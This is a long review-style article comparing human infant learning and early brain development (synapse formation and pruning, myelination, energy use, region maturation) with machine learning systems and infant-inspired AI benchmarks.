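# Human infancy and early brain growth as a model for general learning systems

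## Why use a human infant as a model for a learning machine?

The human infant is the best-known example of a learner that starts with few skills and acquires many. A newborn cannot hold up its head. Two years later, the child walks, recognises people and objects, eats clumsily with a spoon, understands hundreds of words and joins some of them into short sentences. Very little of this comes from formal instruction, and the brain is still growing as it learns. For these reasons, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and in developmental psychology, the study of how minds change with age, have compared infants with learning machines since the early years of computing.

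### Turing's child machine

In his essay on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how to program a computer to pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that the task would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty programmers working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day could write that much in fifty years if they discarded nothing, but he wanted a faster method.

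Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer could write just the initial state and leave the rest to a teacher. Turing hoped the initial state would be small, and compared the child's brain to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He did not expect the first child program to be right. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. This would resemble evolution by mutation and selection, but would be faster because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose the repair.

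Turing considered teaching the machine with rewards and punishments, signals that make it more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. He had taught a simple child machine a few things this way, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noted that when a pupil learns only from such signals, the amount of information it receives cannot exceed the number of signals. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So the machine would need other channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give it orders.

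Turing left open how much to build in, saying that a designer might make the machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logic. His comparison of the child's brain to a notebook now looks doubtful. *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack, 2020), a review of infant research for AI engineers, cites scans showing that the brain's wiring pattern in early infancy is very similar to the adult one, and calls it a common mistake to think of the infant brain's architecture as highly immature.

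### Capability, efficiency and kinds of learning

General capability means competence across many kinds of task. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. An infant would fail nearly all of them. Infants are interesting because of how quickly they gain ability, which is separate from how much ability they have. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmark scores measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. Two systems may earn the same score even though one was trained on ten thousand times as much data. The other is more data-efficient, meaning that it gains more ability from a given amount of experience. In *Zero-shot World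 Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) also credit children with the flexibility to take on a task without having seen any examples of it, which AI researchers call zero-shot performance.

Most current AI systems are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these as layers of simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another. The network's parameters are the strengths of the connections between units and some other adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, so nobody writes the rules by hand.

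Kinds of learning differ in where the desired output comes from. In supervised learning a person provides it, for instance by labelling a photograph "cat". In self-supervised learning the data provide it: the network sees part of a recording and predicts another part. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, put this as a procedure that splits each raw sample into an input $x_{\text{in}}$ and a target $x_{\text{tar}}$, after which training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average error $\mathcal{L}$ of the network $f_\theta$ as small as possible:

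$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

With video, the input might be one frame and the target the next. (Supervised learning fits the same formula, with a human label as the target.) Reinforcement learning works through action. The learner needs a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing an action $a_t$ in each state $s_t$ of the world, that earns the most reward $r$ over time, with a discount $\gamma$ below 1 so that later rewards count for less:

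$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Infants seem to do something like both, learning from observation and from trial and error. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as they can human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces, apparently just from what they have seen. They learn to walk by trial and error, rolling, crawling and wobbling, rather than starting by imitating adults. Dupoux and colleagues explain that each kind of learning has a weakness. A learner that only observes has trouble telling causes from coincidences and cannot choose what to look at next, while one that relies on reward often needs an enormous number of attempts, which is close to what Turing feared. Children switch between the two as the situation requires, whereas AI developers mostly run them as separate stages in an order they fix in advance.

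The first and largest of those stages is pre-training, in which a network learns broadly before it learns any particular task. The result is a foundation model, a network that developers can reuse for many purposes.

Examples alone don't determine what a learner should conclude about new cases. For instance, a straight line and a wavy curve may pass through the same five points. Whatever in the learner's design makes it favour the line is its inductive bias. Newborns have biases too, such as attending more to patterns that, like faces, have most of their detail in the upper half. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues distinguish such biases from knowledge because, in their view, a bias is part of the learning mechanism, while knowledge is fed into it.

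### Four uses of the infant

People compare learning machines to infants for four purposes: to prove that efficient general learning is possible, to find mechanisms worth copying, to set a benchmark, and to use machines to help explain infants. Arguments about machines that learn "like a baby" often shift from one purpose to another.

The easiest reason to accept is that children prove that efficient language learning is possible. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) points out that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more. But children also have bodies, carers and a starting state that evolution shaped over a very long time, none of which a word count includes. Dupoux and colleagues propose that engineers imitate evolution too, with an outer process that searches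 for good starting states and an inner one in which each candidate learns. This is Turing's loop of building and teaching, with an algorithm replacing the experimenter.

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues draw five lessons about the mechanisms of infant learning, mostly from the first year of life. Brain structure and inborn biases guide what babies take in from the start. Babies pick up statistical regularities across sight, sound and touch together. Their input arrives in phases, because their eyesight sharpens gradually and each new movement lets them see different things. They choose what to attend to, and look longest at things of moderate complexity. They also learn from other people, who adjust their speech and play to suit them. The review reduces these lessons to two differences from ordinary machine learning. Infants have more structure to constrain and guide their learning, and their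 opportunities to learn are richer and more flexible. A journal version followed two years later with three principles, which TU Eindhoven's *Are babies the key to the next generation of artificial intelligence?* (2022) summarises as in-built preferences, datasets that span the senses, and development in which both the experience and the network change.

All this is argument by analogy, and the review acknowledges that some lessons may help only with some tasks. It argued against the assumption that "the data will fix it", but since 2020 data has fixed a great deal, and developers have built very capable systems that apply few of the five lessons. One obvious way to apply the lesson about phases is to give language models their text in a helpful order (a curriculum), but this mostly failed to improve results in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on at most 100 million words.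 The argument for the lessons now has to be that they make learning more efficient.

Using the infant as a benchmark copies only the conditions in which infants learn, so it doesn't rely on an analogy between infants and machines. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, set a contest in which entrants may train a network only on 863 hours of video from cameras on young children's heads, with no components already trained on other data. Entrants therefore can't raise their scores by adding data. Tests then measure how well the network connects words and simple grammar to pictures. Comparing the networks with actual children is difficult because few tests suit both. Lacking such tests, Aw and colleagues assumed that people would score near the maximum on everyday visual tasks and compared their network with the best specialised AI systems instead.

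The fourth purpose is to use learning machines to study infants. Researchers may not raise a child without faces or conversation to see what happens, but they can train a network with any ingredient removed. The psychologist Michael Frank has listed possible reasons for children's efficiency, including the concepts they already have, their use of several senses, and the social interaction in which they hear language (Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*). Researchers can vary these one at a time in models. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that when language models were trained on transcripts of what individual children heard, the probabilities they gave to particular words correlated with children's learning of those words. Such a result can show that the speech around a child contains usable information, but not that the child uses it in the same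 way as the model.

A model that is useful for engineering may not help explain how children learn. One BabyLM entry, by Steuer and colleagues, found that models with better benchmark scores were no better at predicting how people process language. The contest also let entrants run the same text through a network many times, which Warstadt and colleagues think is unlikely to resemble what people do. This repetition matters little to an engineer, but it is a problem for a psychologist who wants a theory of how children learn.

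### How to study a mind that cannot talk

Psychologists base much of what they believe about infants on where babies look and for how long. In a typical experiment, a baby sees one thing repeatedly until its interest fades, and then sees something else. If looking time goes back up, the baby has noticed a difference. Babies also look longer at apparently impossible events, such as magic tricks. But long looks are hard to interpret. Babies tend to prefer a familiar thing while they are still taking it in and a new one once they have finished, so a long look can reflect either preference. And when a baby stares at a magic trick, researchers can't tell from the long look whether the trick violated the baby's expectations about objects or the baby merely noticed an unusual sight.

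Head cameras record egocentric video, which is roughly what the wearer sees. These recordings have shown, for example, that as children get older, faces fill less of their view and hands fill more. But the camera points where the head points, and the child may be looking elsewhere. The recordings also cover only part of a child's life. The 868 hours that Aw and colleagues used came from 34 children and amount to about three months of one child's waking time.

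Imaging measures the brain more directly, but each method has limits. *Modelling Infant Development* (O'Doherty, 2026), a lecture at Stanford, compares three of them. Electroencephalography (EEG), which reads electrical activity at the scalp, measures the timing of brain activity well but its location poorly. Near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light through the skull to track blood oxygen, works well with babies who move around and in natural settings, but it also locates activity only roughly. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects magnetic fields, measures both timing and location well, but the version best suited to infants is still new. None of these methods works well for the underside of the brain, where adults do much of their visual recognition.

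Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can measure activity in the underside of the brain if the baby stays awake, fairly still and interested. O'Doherty and her colleagues used it with two-month-olds, who watched 36 pictures from 12 categories loom towards them for three seconds each. Activity in this region already differed by category. This is an average over 101 infants, and a baby may not be able to act on a difference that a scanner can detect.

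Researchers mostly measure early vocabulary by asking parents to tick words off a list. Frank (2026) relies on such lists in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* and notes that they partly measure how much a child talks, as well as vocabulary size.

### The first two years

Children reach milestones at quite different ages. A healthy child may take its first steps alone at nine months or at seventeen, so the timetable below is approximate.

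| Typical age | What the child can do | What it changes in the child's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Sees dimly and with little detail; prefers speech to other sounds | Sees mostly what carers bring close |
| 4 to 5 months | Reaches for objects and grasps them | Sees and feels the same object together |
| 6 months | Sees far more sharply than at birth | Can pick out detail across a room |
| 6 to 9 months | Understands a few common words | Can start to link speech with things in view |
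| 8 to 10 months | Crawls | Goes where it likes, with a view largely of floor |
| About 12 months | Walks; says a first word or two | Fetches distant objects and shows them to people |
| 18 to 24 months | Joins two words, then makes short sentences | Can ask, refuse and get answers |

Babies understand language months before they can speak it, so a record of what they say underestimates what they have learned. Movement also affects learning because it largely determines what a baby sees and touches next.

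### Broad ability by another route

The example of the human infant is no longer needed to show that a learning machine can be general, because AI systems with broad ability now exist and were developed without anything like a childhood. Developers pre-train a network on billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, then refine it with labelled examples and rewards. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to Bengio and colleagues, and such systems have passed professional licensing exams in law and medicine.

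This route has not produced the same breadth from as little experience as a child has. Good curated data are finite, as Lin and colleagues note, and cameras on robots and smart glasses record a view much more like a baby's, in which what people say often has little to do with what is in sight. Dupoux and colleagues also complain that AI models, once in use, learn "essentially *nothing*". That is slightly overstated, since a language model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, but its parameters ordinarily stay the same until engineers train it again. Whether AI developers should follow the infant's path at all is a separate dispute. The open scientific question is how to get broad ability from little data, and in particular what a machine would have to start with to learn from some thousands of waking hours what now takes a large part of the internet.

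## How does the human brain grow in the first years?

The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain that handles most perception and planning. At birth it already has nearly all the neurons (nerve cells) it will ever have, and its long-distance wiring is largely in place. Over the next few years, as the child learns, the neurons grow and the connections between them multiply, and then many of those connections disappear.

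### The order of construction

The brain develops in six main, overlapping steps. First, stem cells deep in the fetal brain divide to produce neurons. In the cortex, this starts about six weeks after conception and is mostly over before the last third of pregnancy. The new neurons then migrate outwards, many by climbing along the fibres of supporting cells. *Development of the basic architecture of neocortical circuitry in the human fetus* (Kostović, 2024) dates the dense layer where they settle to between 8 and 12 weeks after conception. This layer begins to divide into the layers of the mature cortex between 22 and 26 weeks.

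Third, each neuron grows an axon, the long fibre that carries its signals, and branching dendrites that receive signals from others. Sarnat (2023), in *Sequences of synaptogenesis in the human fetal and neonatal brain*, detected axons heading for the cortex from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, as early as the twelfth week of pregnancy. The fourth step is synaptogenesis, in which an axon reaches its target and forms a synapse, a connection between two nerve cells. Using an electron microscope, Kostović found no synapses in the cortex at seven and a half weeks after conception, but did find them from about eight weeks on. These early synapses carry spontaneous activity, so fetal circuits are active well before the baby has anything to look at. Sarnat stained more than 200 fetal and newborn brains for a protein found in synapses and saw the same sequence at the same ages across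 brains, which suggests that the timetable is mostly inborn.

The number of synapses rises rapidly after birth. Kostović puts the peak between 1 and 2.5 years of age, though some regions peak later. Once this early surplus has formed, the brain removes synapses in a process called pruning.

The sixth, myelination, wraps nerve fibres in an insulating sheath that speeds up their signals. It can lag far behind synaptogenesis. In the brainstem's main breathing centre, Sarnat found the first synapses at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but myelination of the nerve tract running through it starts only at 33 weeks. Much of the brain's myelination happens after birth. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) describes it as spreading quickly during the first year, from the top of the brain downwards and from back to front, but taking longer in the regions that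 combine different kinds of information.

### Size and energy

A newborn's brain has roughly a third of its adult volume, though estimates vary with the method used to measure it. It reaches about 70 per cent by the first birthday, just over 80 per cent by the second, and more than 90 per cent by age six. Since few new neurons form after birth, most of the added volume is dendrites, synapses, supporting cells and myelin.

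A young child's brain uses a lot of energy. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, estimated how much by combining MRI scans with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, the tissue takes up. At birth, the brain's glucose use equalled 52.5 per cent of the body's resting energy use in boys and 59.8 per cent in girls. The share peaked in childhood at about 66 per cent in boys and 65 per cent in girls. As a share of a child's total daily energy needs, including movement and growth, the peak was about 43 per cent in boys and 44 per cent in girls. An adult brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy.

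Earlier estimates showed the brain's share of resting energy falling during early childhood. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives figures of 87 per cent for a newborn and 44 per cent for a five-year-old. Newborns have the largest brains relative to their bodies, but the PET data suggest that each gram of brain uses more fuel later on. According to a Harvard University account of Kuzawa's work, the brain's energy use peaks at age five, and brain growth isn't the reason.

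Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the largest share of energy, and that growth speeds up again as that share falls. They interpret this as a trade-off in which the brain's energy use leaves less for the body's growth. The timing matches closely, but this is a correlation, and other changes during childhood could also slow growth.

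Cusack and colleagues estimate that a baby consumes about 270,000 kilocalories in its first year, a little over 300 kilowatt-hours for brain and body together. They estimate that training large self-supervised networks takes thousands of times as much energy.

### How large is the surplus, and how long does pruning last?

The best human evidence comes from counting spines, the tiny knobs on dendrites that hold most excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, counted spines in one area of the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in planning and self-control. The tissue came from 32 people who had died at ages from one week to 91 years, and the people counting didn't know the age for any sample.

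In childhood, spines were two to three times as dense as in adults. On the neurons that connect one part of the cortex to another, density peaked between about two and a half and seven years. It began to fall at seven to nine years on some branches, but not until seventeen on others, and reached the adult level only at about thirty. The "neoteny" in the title means slowed development, in which juvenile features last longer than in related species. Neuroscientists had generally believed that pruning ended in early adolescence, but the influential earlier study behind that belief included only one brain between the ages of 15 and 32. Petanjek and colleagues had more brains in that range, but still few, so the age of thirty is approximate. Each brain also provides a spine count at only one age, and researchers cannot track the same person's spines over time.

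Spine density can fall without any loss of spines, because lengthening dendrites spread the same number of spines further apart. In this part of the human brain, dendrites reach their adult length during the third year, so the later fall in density probably reflects a real loss of spines.

In monkeys, the balance between growing and losing spines differs between brain regions. *Pyramidal cell development* (Elston and Fujita, 2014) reviews experiments in which researchers injected dye into single neurons and counted the spines on all the branches around the base of the cell. In the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, neurons lose more spines after birth than they grow. In the prefrontal cortex, the average neuron grew about 15,900 spines after birth and lost about 7,400, so a neuron can gain synapses overall even when pruning removes thousands of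 them.

### Why grow synapses only to delete them?

*Synaptic Pruning in Development* (Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin, 1998) proposes that pruning makes the best use of a limited supply of synapses. The paper proves that the more obvious explanation, that pruning removes mistakes, is wrong for a network with Hebbian synapses, which strengthen when the two cells they join are active together.

The calculation concerns an associative memory, a network that stores patterns of activity and recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Each stored pattern pushes the strength of a given synapse up or down a little. After many patterns the strengths follow a bell curve, with most synapses near the middle because the pushes have largely cancelled out. Let $z$ be the strength of a synapse on this curve, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $f(z)$ be its strength after pruning. During recall,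 a neuron adds up its inputs to decide whether to be active. The signal is the difference in its average input between the cases where it should be active and where it should not, and the noise is the interference from all the other stored patterns. Mimura, Kimoto and Okada, in *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following over-growth*, restate the result:

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \;\propto\; \frac{E[z\,f(z)]}{\sqrt{E[f(z)^2]}}$$

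With no pruning, $f(z)=z$ and the right-hand side equals 1, its maximum. Every synapse therefore helps at least slightly, and a network that has the resources to keep them all should do so.

Now suppose it can afford only a fraction $c$ of them. If it grows just that many, it has to choose before it has learned anything, which amounts to choosing at random, and the ratio falls to $\sqrt{c}$. If instead it grows them all, learns, and then deletes the weakest, it loses the synapses that were contributing least. The formula gives these values:

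| Share of synapses kept | Ratio if chosen at random | Ratio if the weakest are deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The number of patterns a network can store rises with the square of this ratio. A network that overgrew and was then pruned to half its synapses can therefore store nearly twice as many patterns as one that grew only half (0.93 against 0.50 of the full network's capacity). Mimura and colleagues showed that for very small $c$ the advantage approaches a factor of $2|\log c|$, so it keeps growing slowly as the network gets sparser.

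A brain would also need some way of finding its weak synapses. Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Neuronal Regulation Implements Efficient Synaptic Pruning*, propose one that needs no central control. Synapses continually decay, and each neuron compensates by multiplying the strengths of all its incoming synapses by the same factor, which restores its usual level of input. If two synapses of strength 10 and 1 each lose 0.5, they fall to 9.5 and 0.5. Multiplying both by 1.1 brings the total back to 11, but leaves the strong synapse at 10.45 and the weak one at 0.55. After enough rounds the weak one vanishes. In simulations, networks pruned this way still recalled their memories well after losing 40 to 60 per cent of their synapses, whereas random deletion ruined recall at about 20 per cent.

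This shows that overgrowth can be useful, but it doesn't show that the brain overgrows for this reason. The model stores a fixed set of random patterns and then prunes, while a child keeps learning throughout the twenty-odd years that pruning lasts.

### Pruning a brain and pruning an artificial network

Engineers also prune artificial neural networks, commonly by training a network and then setting its weakest connections to zero, much as in the Chechik model. Neuroscience News' *Learning Depends on Refining Existing Neural Connections* describes simulations in which deep networks trained on language kept their accuracy after heavy pruning. This pruning has only a limited resemblance to pruning in the brain.

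A child's brain grows and prunes connections while the child learns. Pruning varies by region, and much of the prefrontal cortex's development consists of growth that outweighs the losses. An ordinary artificial network, by contrast, starts with all its connections and adds none. Engineers usually prune it late, so that the finished product needs less computation.

The rule that connections strengthen with use does not fully explain how the brain develops either. In the monkey's visual cortex, large numbers of dendritic spines disappear even though the animal uses its eyes all day. Elston and Fujita suggest adding "use it but you still might lose it" to the familiar slogan "use it or lose it".

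A shortage of energy may explain why adults have a sparse network, but children keep the surplus synapses for years. The ages at which prefrontal spines are densest include the age at which the brain uses its largest share of the body's energy. If saving energy were the only consideration, the brain would be unlikely to keep so many synapses at that age. Children presumably benefit from the extra synapses while they have them, but the memory calculation omits this benefit because it measures only the network that remains after pruning.

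### What already works in the first months

Brain scans of young babies show much of the organisation seen in adults. Diffusion MRI, which traces nerve fibres from the way water moves along them, shows adult-like wiring. In the studies that Cusack and colleagues review, even some subtle differences between neighbouring regions resemble those in adults, though many of a newborn's fibres still lack myelin.

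Newborns also have resting-state networks, sets of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together at rest. Researchers have found adult-like versions for hearing, vision, movement and executive control, which covers planning and holding back impulses. Newborns can't plan, so having a network is poor evidence of having the matching ability. But parts of the cortex respond to the world very early. Touching different limbs activates different places in the brain even in babies born prematurely. By three months, learning a sequence of pictures changes activity in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

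*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind the Stanford lecture, provides the most detailed evidence on early vision. The researchers scanned 130 two-month-olds with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and got usable data from 101. They also analysed data from 44 babies at nine months and 17 adults. According to Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck* (2026), the babies lay on a beanbag in sound-cancelling headphones and looked at pictures of things like cats, trees and shopping carts.

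The analysis compared the pattern of activity for each picture with the pattern for every other picture, using pairs of scans from different babies. Averaging over the pairs gave a table of which pictures the infant brain treats as similar. The researchers could compare such tables across ages, even though the brains differ in size. In the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, the two-month-olds' table correlated with the adults' at 0.58, rising to 0.65 at nine months. Pictures from the same category produced similar patterns even after the researchers allowed for size, colour and two measures of shape. The split between animate and inanimate things was there at two months but weak, with a correlation of 0.20, against 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. (Brains of all ages put the rubber duck with the animals.)

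The team then showed the same pictures to AlexNet, an artificial network for recognising images. Versions trained on large sets of photographs matched the babies' patterns better than an untrained version with random connection strengths, whether or not the training used labels. The ventral cortex most resembled the network's deep layers, which respond to complex features. Features that a machine can learn from images therefore help describe a two-month-old's brain, but the comparison does not show whether babies learn them the same way. At two months, babies have little experience and their sight is blurry, and O'Doherty and colleagues leave open how much of the category structure is present from birth.

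The lateral occipitotemporal cortex, on the side of the brain, responds strongly to objects in adults but showed no reliable category structure in the babies. The ventral region already had this structure, so visual development can't simply proceed from simple areas to complex ones. In The Transmitter's article *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, Cusack, who led the research group, suggested that the lateral region may need experience of reaching and grasping.

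The findings are more secure for groups than for individuals. A baby's patterns at two months were no closer to its own at nine months than to another baby's, probably because single scans are so noisy. Of the 130 two-month-olds, 29 had been born early and spent time in intensive care, but the main results held in a smaller sample of full-term babies who kept fairly still. The researchers also chose the pictures partly because they produced strong and distinct responses in adult brains, so the agreement might be weaker for randomly chosen objects. O'Doherty also asked whether the babies know what a cat is.

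## Do a child's abilities mature together or one after another?

The scans of two-month-olds suggest that even parts of a single sense can mature at different times. Neuroscientists have argued for about forty years over whether each region of the cortex matures on its own schedule or the whole cortex matures at once. The early argument centered on two synapse counts that supported opposite conclusions.

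### Two counts of synapses

In 1986, the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic and his colleagues published synapse counts from the areas of the macaque monkey cortex that handle sight, touch and movement, and from the prefrontal cortex. As Elston and Fujita recount, synapse density peaked at about the same age in all four areas, between two and three and a half months after birth, although most neuroscientists had expected the prefrontal cortex to develop last. A later study of the prefrontal cortex alone, using 25 monkeys ranging from early fetuses to a 20-year-old, found much the same timing.

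The monkey results prompted Peter Huttenlocher and Arun Dabholkar of the University of Chicago to examine human brains after death. Their 1997 study found that synapse density peaked at about three months in the auditory cortex, which handles sound, and at about four to eight months in the primary visual cortex. It peaked at three and a half years in the prefrontal region, according to UChicago Medicine's *Connections in brain provide clues to learning* (1997). Pruning ended by age 12 in the auditory cortex and in mid-adolescence in the prefrontal region.

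The age at which prefrontal synaptic density peaks is uncertain. Huttenlocher (1979), in *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex*, counted synapses in 21 brains, from newborns to 90-year-olds, and put the peak at one to two years. The 1997 results show only that it comes after fifteen months, and researchers who cite them have put it as late as five years. So few young brains were available that one unusual child could change the estimate considerably.

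In *Synaptogenesis and Development of Pyramidal Neuron Dendritic Morphology in the Chimpanzee Neocortex*, Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2014) found that synapse density in chimpanzees, one of our closest living relatives, peaked at three to five years in all four regions studied. The peak came late, as in humans, and at about the same age across regions, as in macaques. The study had only six newborns and five adults, so it could have missed a modest difference between regions.

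| Species | Region | Age when synapse density peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque | Vision, touch, movement and prefrontal | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Chimpanzee | Vision, touch, movement and prefrontal | 3 to 5 years |
| Human | Hearing | About 3 months |
| Human | Vision | About 4 to 8 months |
| Human | Prefrontal | Between 1 and 5 years, depending on the account |

### Why the counts may disagree

Humans and macaques may really differ, but monkeys could also have a lag that is hard to detect because their brains develop faster. Nishio, Liu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation across depth and hierarchy* that macaque brains develop about four times as fast as human ones. At that rate, a one-year lag between two human regions would last three months in a monkey, and a study with a few animals at each age might miss it. A human lag of more than three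 years would become nearly ten months and be much easier to detect. The comparison therefore depends heavily on when the human prefrontal peak occurs, which is uncertain. It also depends on the choice of regions, because the earliest human peak was in the auditory cortex, which Rakic's team did not sample.

Both studies also measured synapse density, which, like spine density, can fall even when no synapses are lost. If new myelin and other growth enlarge a region by a quarter, its synapse density falls by a fifth. Two regions that enlarge at different ages could then appear to peak at different ages. Elston and Fujita point out that neither original dataset was corrected for growth, myelination or cell death. Later studies corrected for myelin and blood vessels and found differences between layers of the cortex, but they did not settle the question.

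The units differ as well. *Extension of cortical synaptic development distinguishes humans from chimpanzees and macaques* gives the macaque counts per unit of area and the human counts per unit of volume. An electron microscope shows thin slices, and a large synapse turns up in more slices than a small one. If $N_V$ is the true number of synapses per unit of volume, $D$ their average size across the slices and $t$ the thickness of a slice, the number visible per unit of area is roughly

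$$N_A = N_V\,(D + t)$$

If the slices are 0.1 micrometres thick and the synapses grow from 0.3 to 0.5 micrometres, the count per area rises by half even though no new synapses have formed. Chomiak and Hu (2017) add in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Cortical Maturation* that the angle of the cut affects how many synapses an observer can recognise. We can't tell from this which of the two studies was wrong, if either was.

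Separating the growth of synapses from their loss resolves some of the disagreement. Even in macaques, the species whose data support simultaneous development, brain regions diverge once pruning begins. Elston and Fujita's group counted dendritic spines in macaques and found that at three and a half months, the densest stretches of dendrite had about 30 spines per 10 micrometres in every region. By adulthood, they had about 6 in the primary visual cortex and 25 in the prefrontal cortex. *Longitudinal analysis of the developing rhesus monkey brain using magnetic resonance imaging* reviews synapse counts that show a similar pattern. Synapse numbers rise together, then begin to decline after two years in the visual cortex and after three in the prefrontal cortex.

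The answer also depends on which part of the neuron one measures. In Bianchi's chimpanzees, synapse density rose in step across regions, but dendrites matured in one region after another. In infants, prefrontal neurons had dendrites 22 per cent shorter than the average for the other regions, with 44 per cent fewer spines. They were still the simplest neurons in the sample at five to six years, but were the most complex in adults.

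A pooled analysis of 130 studies supported a real difference between species. Human synapses matured from the back of the cortex to the front, while macaque synapses matured everywhere at once. The Transmitter's *New studies reveal how autism might alter synapse formation, pruning* describes the result, which a Princeton group presented at a conference in 2021. Pooling gives more data, but it can't correct a bias that the original counts share.

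### What scans of growing babies add

Unlike synapse counts, MRI can follow the same child over time. Natu, Rosenke and colleagues (2021), in *Infants’ cortex undergoes microstructural growth coupled with myelination during development*, scanned 13 sleeping babies between birth and six months, seven of them at all three planned ages. They measured R1, the rate at which water in the tissue recovers after a magnetic pulse. R1 rises in proportion to myelin.

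At birth, R1 was highest in the primary visual cortex and fell step by step towards the higher visual areas, which combine its signals to represent objects and locations. Some of those higher areas then developed about 28 per cent faster, and several had caught up by six months, contrary to the older expectation that the areas most mature at birth would also myelinate fastest. The very highest areas measured also started behind, but they developed at a more ordinary pace.

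These visual areas all develop at once, from different starting points and at different speeds. Natu and colleagues suggest that the more mature primary areas provide a scaffold, and that the richness of what a baby sees then speeds up myelination further along the visual pathway. The scans fit this idea but don't test it, since nobody varied what the babies saw.

The order is clearer over a longer span. Nishio and colleagues compared 1,730 people aged 5 to 36 with 33 macaques aged up to three years, using an MRI ratio that partly reflects myelin. In both species, the ratio rose more steeply in sensory and motor regions than in association regions, which combine information from several sources. It also levelled off later in association regions, but this delay was statistically significant only in humans, which may be because the study included so few macaques. The human data begin too late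 to cover infancy.

Some evidence from newborns doesn't fit a sequence. *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth* tested whether sensory and motor areas have a more consistent layout across newborns than other areas, as they might if they matured first, and found that they do not. Teissier and Pierani (2021) think no one has formally demonstrated that the cortical hierarchy matures in order, because it has too many different properties. The most defensible reading is that the development of human brain regions overlaps heavily, with sensory regions generally ahead and association regions taking longest to finish.

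### From synapses to abilities

None of this evidence measures what a child can do. Huttenlocher and Dabholkar did not test anyone's ability in music or calculus, but UChicago Medicine drew lessons for schools from their 1997 counts. It said that children learn music and languages easily because the auditory cortex is still developing, and that most students cannot grasp calculus before their teens because the frontal region matures last.

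In mice, synapse counts can be a poor guide to learning. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* (Wildenberg, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports counts from neurons reconstructed from electron microscope images. In one layer of the mouse's visual cortex, a micrometre of dendrite carried 0.87 spine synapses at 14 days, 1.63 at 36 days and 2.1 at 105 days, when a mouse is already an adult. Synapses were therefore still accumulating after the critical period, which runs from about day 14 to day 36 and in which experience has a strong effect that it later has only weakly or not at all. Each figure comes from a single animal, but the rise is large.

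Measures of myelin in babies have so far predicted little about later ability. *Cortical and white matter myelination proceed in concert during early infancy* (Zika, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 273 babies soon after birth, which showed that the cortex and the nerve fibres leading to it myelinate in step. About two hundred of these children took developmental tests at 17 to 25 months. How closely myelination in the two tissues matched at birth accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in movement scores and had no detectable relation to language or cognition.

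### How one ability feeds another

Abilities can also follow one another through a developmental cascade, in which progress in one ability, such as walking, changes the input to another, such as word learning.

Walking frees a baby's hands to carry things. The psychologist Lana Karasik and her colleagues watched babies share objects with their mothers, and found that crawlers mostly held objects up from where they sat, while walkers more often carried them over. Mothers tended to respond to an approaching baby by talking about what to do with the object, such as opening it. Babies who walk therefore hear words about the objects they are carrying.

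Eric Walle and Joseph Campos studied whether vocabulary grows when babies start walking. They followed 44 babies from 10 to 13.5 months, collecting reports on movement and language every two weeks. After babies began to walk, they understood and said more words than their increasing age would predict. In a separate comparison at about 12.5 months, walkers had larger vocabularies than crawlers of the same age.

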